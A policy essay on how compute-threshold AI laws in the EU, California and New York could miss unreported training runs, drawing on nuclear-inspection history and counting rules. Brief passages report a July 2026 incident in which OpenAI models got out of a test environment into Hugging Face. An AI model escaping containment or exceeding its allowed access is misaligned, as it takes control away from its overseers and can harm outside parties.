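# Unreported training runs: why verified declarations can leave out a run, and how regulators could find it

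## Compute thresholds and the reports developers must make

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law attaches duties to an AI model. The European Union has set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California and New York have set theirs at 10^26. In all three places, officials learn which models exceed the threshold mainly from the companies that trained them. A training run is undeclared if the rules required the developer to report it and the developer did not. Whether anyone else could find such a run depends partly on the law and partly on computing.

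### What the laws count

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. To train such a model, a developer runs text through it as tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This long first phase, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. Developers usually then change the weights further, either by training on smaller, more selective data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs they like (reinforcement learning). A training run is one continuous or linked series of computations that produces or changes a model's weights, so a single run can include all of these phases.

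Nearly all of the work in training a model is multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for regulating by FLOP. Models trained with more computation have generally performed better. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts and knows it before release, which is not true of most measures of what a model can do. Outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. Larger runs also cost more, so the duties fall on the richest companies. The European Commission put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run in the tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues accept that training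 computation will not always be a good proxy. Developers need less of it each year to reach the same level of capability, and some techniques applied after pre-training add a great deal of capability for little extra computation.

### Two ways to estimate training computation

The simpler estimate uses the model itself:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active parameters go into the formula.

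The other estimate ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training computation ≈ chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the workload achieves. It never gets near 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

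Llama 3.1 405B shows how the two fit together. Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the first formula, and with 405 billion parameters that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra cost of long texts, comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. On the hardware side, Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the common 16-bit number format. Take 40% utilisation and a run of 67 days as an illustration (these two figures are assumptions, chosen to fit). Sixty-seven days is about 5.8 million seconds, so:

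16,384 × (5.8 × 10^6 s) × (10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Sixty-seven days is plausible, since large runs usually last two to four months, but the compute estimate depends heavily on utilisation. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would have to allow for anything from 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP (at 20% utilisation) to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP (at 60%).

When a developer supplies all the inputs, the two methods usually agree, and even with some guesswork they differ by at most a factor of two. That difference doesn't matter for Llama, which is well over the European threshold and well under the American one on either method. But a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 could fall on either side of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. They want developers to report both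 estimates so that a regulator can compare them.

By the same arithmetic, Meta's 16,384 chips, at 40% utilisation, would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 18 days and the 10^26 threshold in about 177. In July 2024, xAI had 100,000 H100s in one cluster in Memphis. At the same utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 in under three days and 10^26 in about a month.

### Who must report what, and when

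| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| First report about a model | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | Public report, at or before deployment | Public report, at or before deployment |
| Reports about the company | Technical documentation, on request | Published safety framework | Published safety framework; disclosure statement to the state |
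| Risks from internal use | No separate quarterly report | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the state every three months |
| Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In both states, only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must produce the safety framework and the quarterly summaries. The same revenue threshold applies to New York's disclosure statement.

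The European Union has the earliest reporting point of the three. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as the text stood on 27 July 2026, the developer (the Act's word is "provider") must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this category.

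That second trigger exists because training on this scale takes planning. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, cites the upfront allocation of computing resources. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. The developer can therefore properly notify the European Commission before the run starts, though the notice will contain little about a model that does not yet exist. Both triggers, crossing the threshold and knowing that it will be crossed, depend on information held inside the company.

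The European Commission's *Article 53* obliges developers to keep technical documentation, provide it on request and cooperate with the authorities. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the computational resources and energy used for the model. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may demand these documents and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. However, the request goes to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Commission must already have a company, and normally a model, in mind.

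The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* reported that day. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the developers, says the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed them that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft and how they work with outside evaluators. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, and Virkkunen said the Commission had picked those that had not published the required summary of their training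 data or had not answered informal questions. The requests are sensible, but none of the subjects Virkkunen listed involved searching for models that nobody had notified to the Commission.

A similar example concerns an incident rather than a training run. In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. In both accounts, the EU learned of the incident from OpenAI.

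### The American laws

In the United States, the 10^26 threshold first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about computing clusters with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s or more, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York kept the threshold for models but not the one for clusters.

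California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer does not have to notify the state when it starts such a run or passes the threshold. The first document about a particular model is a transparency report, which the developer publishes before or when it deploys the model. The report must include the release date, the languages and the intended uses, but it does not have to include the amount of training computation.

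Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. This summary is the nearest thing to an early signal. It could alert the state to an unreleased model, but only if the developer had treated the model as a frontier model and assessed it.

New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. Governor Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill adds a requirement that resembles registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people, but it need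 not name any model or run. This could change, because the new office that receives the statements can require more information in them, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority of the office's parent department as broad.

Illinois passed an AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), the act covers development as well as deployment and adds a yearly third-party audit, but its main disclosures are still due at deployment. An outside auditor working inside the company each year might notice things that a reader of its transparency reports would not.

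Congress has passed no comparable statute. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The White House issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

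### Where the developer's word comes in

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a California approach in which companies disclose information and government bodies verify it. That is also a fair description of the European system. Both systems verify developers' claims, so when a developer leaves out a run, there is no claim to verify.

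Lawmakers have partly recognised the problem of unreported training runs. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour definitions that people other than the developer can check. Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a systemic-risk model that it "becomes aware" of without having been notified, but does not specify how the Commission would become aware.

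Public counts can also miss training runs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which by June 2025 had found that 12 developers had trained 33 models that reached the European threshold. The count covers only models that developers had made public. Rijo also writes that compute is "easy to count and hard to fake", which seems right for runs that someone is already counting. Erben and colleagues treat finding an undeclared run as a separate problem from checking the amount of compute a developer has declared, and they doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

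## Correct declarations and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything the developer stated about the declared runs is true, and complete if it includes every run the developer had to declare. A verifier checks correctness by working through the runs on the developer's list. Checking completeness requires knowing which runs should be on the list, and often only the developer knows that.

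Let D be the set of runs that a developer declares and R the set of runs that the rules require it to declare.

- Correct: for every run in D, the developer's statements about that run are true.
- Complete: every run in R is also in D (R ⊆ D).

Neither property implies the other. A developer that declares nothing has made a correct declaration, since it has stated nothing false. If a developer lists every run but halves all the figures, its declaration is complete but incorrect.

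### Three models, two declarations

Suppose a developer trains three models in a year, all above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Model A takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, model B takes 3 × 10^25 and model C takes 4 × 10^25. The developer notifies the European Commission of A and B, truthfully and in detail, and doesn't mention C.

The Commission's staff estimate the computation by both methods and get the declared figures each time. They find no contradictions in the technical documentation. They might even ask for a proof that the stated data and procedure produced the two models. Every check passes, as it should, because what the developer wrote about A and B is true. But the developer has still broken the law, and 44% of the training computation it should have reported is missing.

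Stricter checks on model A would not reveal C, because they use only information about model A. To find C, the Commission would need information from another source, such as a tip from an employee, a cloud provider's records or a count of the developer's chips. C would have taken about 71 days on a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, at 40% utilisation. Somebody who knew about the cluster could ask what it was used for during that time.

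In another version of the example, the developer documents all three models but gives C's training computation as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Erben and colleagues call this under-reporting and distinguish it from not declaring a model at all. A developer that under-reports escapes only the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk, while one that doesn't declare a model escapes all of its duties for that model.

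Under-reporting is also hard to detect, but the regulator at least knows that the model exists and can compare the stated computation with the stated chips, training time and energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. The false figure for C is too low by a factor of about 4.4, which is a larger error than honest estimates usually have but smaller than the tenfold gap. If the developer falsified all the inputs consistently, the estimates would agree, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect such fraud.

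To find models that nobody has declared, regulators can start by identifying who rents a lot of computing and who owns large clusters. A few methods could help both to check declarations and to find missing ones. Staff can report a false declaration or an undeclared model. A regulator could also test a model and use its performance to estimate roughly how much computation went into it, but this requires access to the model, and a developer can keep an undeclared model to itself.

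A single false figure can cause both violations. If C's false figure keeps it off the list of models notified to the Commission, the technical documentation is incorrect and the list is incomplete, so it helps to specify which declaration one means.

### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues), gives the most careful breakdown of the problem. It examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, defined as work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Organisations would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four subgoals, shown here with the ways the developer of model C could violate them.

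| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | A violation involving model C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of computation are as described | The developer declares C but understates its computation |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The developer declares C truthfully but skipped a required safety test |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses | The developer trains C on a cluster the verifier knows about and doesn't declare the run |
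| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters | The developer trains C on chips the verifier doesn't know about |

Subgoal 1.A is correctness, and 2.A and 2.B together are completeness. Subgoal 1.B is separate from both, because a developer can break a rule and still submit a correct and complete declaration that shows the violation, perhaps hoping that nobody reads it closely.

Baker and colleagues apply 1.A to training, inference (running a finished model for users), and work unrelated to AI. This matters for undeclared runs because a developer could describe a training run as something else. The verifier would then need to test a false declaration rather than look for a missing one.

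The four subgoals cover every large use of AI chips. Any such use took place on either a declared cluster or an undeclared one. If 2.B holds, there are no large undeclared clusters, so it took place on a declared one. If 2.A holds, the developer declared the use. If 1.A holds, the developer described it accurately, and if 1.B holds, the use as described complies with the rules. If there is a large violation, at least one of the four must therefore fail to hold. In practice, a verifier will never be certain about any of them, and doubt about each one adds to the doubt about whether there were no large violations.

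Baker and colleagues note an exception in a footnote, because small violations can add up. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer does 6 × 10^24 of a run undeclared on a known cluster and another 6 × 10^24 on a hidden one. Neither part reaches the threshold, but the whole run comes to 1.2 × 10^25. They propose a buffer. If the verifier looks for anything above 5 × 10^24 in each place, two undetected parts cannot add up to more than 10^25. The verifier must then be able to find runs half the size, and smaller still to guard against a run split into more than two parts.

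Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a verifier would catch a false description 95% of the time, a prohibited use 90% of the time, a hidden cluster 60% of the time and an undeclared use of a known cluster 30% of the time. A developer that wants to hide a violation and knows these odds will choose the undeclared use of a known cluster. Raising the 95% to 99% with better proofs about declared runs would not improve the chance of catching this developer.

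That is an approximation which, as they acknowledge, ignores cost and small violations that add up. A developer that wanted a hidden cluster would have to buy and house thousands of chips without anybody noticing, and it might accept a higher risk of detection to avoid the expense. The argument also assumes that the developer is trying to deceive. One that omits a run by mistake, or because its lawyers read a definition differently, isn't looking for the weakest point, and clearer rules might do more to prevent such omissions than better detection. Still, the reasoning seems right for deliberate omission, and it counts against the European and Californian laws, which are weakest on undeclared runs.

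"Completeness" has a different meaning in cryptography, where a proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound if a dishonest prover cannot prove a false one. Cryptographic completeness protects honest provers from rejection, whereas a complete declaration protects the verifier from omissions. Our developer could use a complete and sound proof system to prove true statements about models A and B, and its declaration would still be incomplete. The two meanings are easy to confuse because Baker and colleagues take "prover" and "verifier" from computer security, while their phrase "correct and complete" matches the language of nuclear inspectors, whose framework they adapted.

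### What nuclear inspectors learned

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and allow the agency to inspect. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes the agency's two tasks as verifying that declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the state has not diverted declared material to weapons, and complete if the state has no undeclared material or activities.

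For about twenty years the IAEA concentrated on correctness. Inspectors measured the material at declared facilities, compared it with the operators' books, and used seals and cameras to keep track of it between visits. The IAEA (1999) later acknowledged that this approach had "tacitly assumed" that states declared everything. On routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed points within a facility. The agency had the legal authority to look for undeclared material but in practice rarely used it. When states negotiated the standard inspection agreement around 1970, they rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state itself had reported.

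The problem came to light in Iraq in 1991. Iraq had accepted inspections since 1972. But according to Thorne, who served on the IAEA's team for Iraq, the agency knew only what its inspectors had gathered on twice-yearly visits to facilities at one research centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered a search of its whole nuclear programme. During the second inspection, the Iraqis moved equipment after the chief inspector had told them not to. The team had photographic evidence and concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium.

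The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records a meeting of the agency's board that September. France's representative listed about 100 tons of hidden natural uranium and undeclared sites for building and running enrichment equipment. Iraq had also secretly made three grams of plutonium in a facility that the IAEA was already inspecting. In the terms used by Baker and colleagues, Iraq had broken both 2.A and 2.B. Iraq argued that three grams was insignificant. Germany's representative answered that the agency might well have exempted so small a quantity if Iraq had reported it.

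This discovery depended on a military defeat, a Security Council mandate and intelligence from other governments. Canada's representative warned the board that inspectors might not have the same authority next time. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who worked on the inspections in Iraq and South Africa, describes the Iraqi operation as quasi-military. It would be a mistake to plan oversight of AI companies around that kind of access.

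North Korea's case is more encouraging at first. According to a history hosted by the UN, its first declaration, on 4 May 1992, included several facilities the IAEA had not officially known about. One was a plant for reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel). North Korea stated that it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and it presented the plutonium and the waste.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, which should match if they come from the same batch of fuel. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the samples did not match each other or the history North Korea had given for the fuel. The agency's head told the Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993, text of the briefing). There had to be other waste from the fuel that produced the plutonium,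 as well as other plutonium from the fuel that produced the waste. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Inspectors checking North Korea's declared material found evidence of undeclared material, because several rounds of reprocessing had left physical residues they could compare. North Korea had also said there was only one round. A statement like that makes a declaration false as well as incomplete, but doesn't by itself make the omission easier to find. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a declared model that performs much better than its stated training could explain.

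The other evidence came from satellite pictures supplied by another government. When IAEA officials visited a building in September 1992, their hosts told them it had one storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower level, since hidden by landscaping, that looked like a store for nuclear waste. The agency asked for access to this building and another site. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. In 2002 the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. In a 2022 report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency wrote that it had had no access to any location in the country since April 2009. The inspectors detected the omission within months, but decades later nobody outside North Korea had been able to establish its size by inspection.

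South Africa signed an inspection agreement in September 1991, and IAEA member states specifically asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. South Africa let the agency's team visit every location it asked to see and handed over operating records going back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required it to keep only five years' worth. The team compared electricity use with claimed production. It also checked whether the amount of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, going into an enrichment plant matched the amount coming out. It found apparent discrepancies, which it thought might come from poor measurement of the low-value leftover uranium. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (September 1992) reported that the team had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

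Six months later, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The team had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had dug two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s and abandoned the site soon afterwards.

The 1992 check did not simply fail, because South Africa's inventory of highly enriched uranium seems to have been sound. South Africa had melted down the uranium from its weapons and returned it to the civilian authority days before the agreement took effect. After more visits and a review of thousands more records, the team concluded in 1993 that the declared quantity was consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa had left out the history of the weapons programme, which the inspectors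 learned of from the president. Whether a declaration is complete depends on what it has to cover, and a full list of what exists today can omit much of the past. Full assurance also took a long time. Olli Heinonen writes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA first counted South Africa among the states with no sign of undeclared nuclear material in its statement for 2010.

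The IAEA's lasting response to these cases was the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997, a template for a further agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state that signs must provide information on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on its manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and can take environmental samples in places the state never declared. The agency also changed the conclusions it was prepared to draw. For a state with only the older agreement, it draws a conclusion only about declared material. It states that it has found no undeclared activities only for states where the protocol is in force. This is a good practice for regulators of training runs to copy, because a regulator that has checked only the declared runs can vouch only for those runs.

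Legal powers have not always been enough. The IAEA can also demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious place. Kelley finds that in roughly fifty years it has not used this power, with two minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that it has in effect forfeited the right. A demand can start a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary.

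### Where the comparison with chips fails

Nuclear work leaves material behind. The IAEA told the Security Council that reprocessing produces about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram of plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but the waste needs proper storage, and satellites can photograph the storage site.

A training run leaves no residue on the chips that an inspector could swab to learn what they computed the year before. It draws electricity and gives off heat while it lasts, but afterwards only a file of weights and whatever logs the developer chooses to keep remain. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. The developer can copy the file, move it abroad or delete it, and use the chips for other work.

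This also limits how well the bookkeeping that inspectors did in South Africa would work for chips. Uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to be somewhere afterwards, so the inspectors could measure what was left and compare it with fifteen years of records. Chip time doesn't persist, so a year later an hour spent on an undeclared run looks the same as an idle hour, unless someone recorded the difference at the time.

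The comparison works better for the chips. They are physical objects, a large training run needs thousands of them, and the buildings that house them use a lot of power. Finding an undeclared cluster is therefore fairly similar to finding an undeclared enrichment plant. An undeclared run on a known cluster has no such counterpart. To rule one out, a verifier has to start collecting evidence before the run takes place.

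## Which runs count and which may lawfully go unreported

A developer that leaves out a run has broken the law only if it had to report that run. The duty to report depends on which computation counts toward the model's total and on whether the law applies to the model.

The most detailed rules on counting are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should as a general rule count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. California's SB 53 has only one sentence on counting, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications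 in the total. Whatever SB 53 leaves unclear will probably be unclear under New York's similar act too.

### Eight hard cases

| Case | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments before the main run | Don't count if only people learned from them | No specific rule |
| Abandoned runs and discarded branches | Probably don't count, but no specific rule | No specific rule |
| Teacher model whose outputs train the declared model | Training the teacher doesn't count; generating private data with it does | No specific rule |
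| Synthetic data | Generation counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | No specific rule |
| Merged models | The training of every merged model counts | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Continuous updating by the same developer | Adds to the same model's total | Counts if the change is material |
| Base model modified by another company | Modifier becomes responsible above one third of the original's computation | Unclear |

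Small experiments are fairly easy to classify. Developers run many of them to choose a design, and the European Commission considers a model's life to begin when the large pre-training run starts. An experiment doesn't count if the staff only learned from it, however much computation it used. But if the developer starts the main run from an experiment's weights, the computation used to produce those weights counts.

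It is harder to say whether abandoned runs must be reported. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before pre-training begins, so a large run intended for the market should be on the Commission's list before the developer abandons it. California ties the transparency report to deployment, so a developer never has to publish one for a model it abandons before then.

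Suppose instead that a developer trains ten branches from the same starting point and releases the best one. The European Commission has a similar rule for synthetic data (training data that an AI model generated). A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100, because it needed all of them to make the choice. By that reasoning all ten branches should count, but under the rule on exploratory experiments only the released one should. The guidelines don't specify which applies, and if the branches make up most of the compute, the two totals could differ by nearly a factor of ten.

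In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The European Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs toward the student's total, but not the computation used to train the teacher, which is often far larger. A student can therefore gain much of the ability of a teacher above the threshold while its own total stays below the threshold. The student might still legally be a systemic-risk model, because the Act's underlying test is capability and the FLOP figure only creates a presumption. The Commission could designate it on that ground. But the duty to notify currently depends on computation alone, so the developer would not have to notify the Commission.

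Public synthetic data doesn't count either, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The exemption makes sense for a company that downloads a dataset, but its wording also seems to cover a company that generates a dataset for its own model and then publishes it.

Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. Under the guidelines, merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold even though the merging itself took almost no computation. Erben and colleagues warn that capabilities don't rise in proportion when developers merge models, and that counting this way could discourage a useful technique. Some developers already routinely merge parallel training branches.

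Reinforcement learning counts everywhere, but it matters whether the total includes the model's practice attempts as well as the weight updates that follow. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models have also been using a larger share of their computation after pre-training. Erben and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training computation for Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek spent around 20% of its computation for the reasoning model R1 after pre-training.

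When a developer keeps updating a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release and receives 4 × 10^23 more every quarter would pass the threshold in the third quarter, so the developer has to track the total. Once the developer has notified the Commission, it doesn't have to do so again for later versions, even if they differ greatly from the first. California requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version.

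In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it and, on this criterion, owe no notice. If the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would fall to a third of the legal threshold of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but neither company seems to have to notify anyone. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative and expects few modifications to meet it at present.

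SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" and leaves it unclear whether that includes another company's model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for further work on a model that was already covered.

### Narrower and broader counts

Erben and colleagues propose that computation should count by default if it contributes directly to the weights of the deployed model. For a doubtful technique, the developer would answer two questions:

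1. Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create inputs made for this model, which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if either answer is yes. AlphaGo Zero's practice games count under the second question because they suited the system's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different system. A general dataset doesn't count, because other developers could reuse it.

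The distinction is less clear for language models. Erben and colleagues use Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, as an example. AllenAI collected answers from several models, including an earlier version of Tülu, had another model score them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues treat the prompts, answers and scores as reusable data and count only the final training step. Under the Commission's guidelines, generating the answers would also count unless AllenAI made them public. Both positions are reasonable, but they could put a developer close to the threshold on different sides of it.

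Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks. They argue that thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten, so an error of this size does little harm. That seems right for choosing a threshold, but less so for deciding who has crossed it. If the developer left the untracked part out of its total, a project of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could appear as about 9.6 × 10^24.

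The first principle in Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is to count all the computation and technical costs of developing a model, including failed branches, teacher models and data preparation. They would let developers leave out open resources that they got for free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. To stop a developer from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

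The other four principles concern administration. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but would have to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised, auditable report. Regulators would set separate thresholds for computation and cost, since a developer can reduce one by increasing the other, for example by paying people to write training data. They would also update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

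The first principle is broad in response to guidance that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published in May 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum recommended counting only end-to-end training, letting the calculation depend on context, and excluding discarded branches and recomputation (working out intermediate results again instead of storing them, to save memory). Casper and colleagues object that these exclusions would let developers move much of a project into exempt categories. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs below $6 million, leaving out the cost of training the teacher model used to improve it.

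The Forum's exclusions have some merit. Recomputation adds operations without changing what the model learns, so counting it could put one developer over the threshold while a rival with more memory trained an identical model below it. The Commission's guidelines, published five months after the paper by Casper and colleagues, also exclude recomputation and come close to the Forum's position on discarded branches. The objection about teacher models is much stronger, because a teacher does make the student more capable. The Commission chose the narrower count on this point.

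### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market. Its definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It also excludes specialised models, so a weather model or a chess program needs no notice under these rules, however much computation its training took. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 are covered, but their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

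Under the usual reading, a purely internal model is out of scope. The law firm Weil gives this as the general answer, with exceptions for models that are essential for providing a product or service or that affect individuals' rights. Both exceptions come from the European Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market, which includes some internal uses.

The word "essential" is open to interpretation. If an unreleased teacher model generates the data for a commercial model, the product could hardly exist in its present form without the teacher. One could say the same of an internal model that does much of a company's programming. But if every model that helps to make a product counts as essential, the research exclusion covers very little.

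Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. In the accompanying legal memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Pistillo sets out four readings of the Act's article on scope that would cover such models. Pistillo then tests these readings against two exceptions, one for models developed solely for scientific research and development, and one for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The scientific research exception is more complicated because much depends on whether a company that uses a model to build its next commercial product is doing only scientific research, which seems doubtful. The argument for coverage is much weaker for a model that a company trains, studies and deletes.

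The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the question more pressing. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it, so a model can evidently affect outsiders without being released. Andrš (2026), who quotes the report in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare), warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

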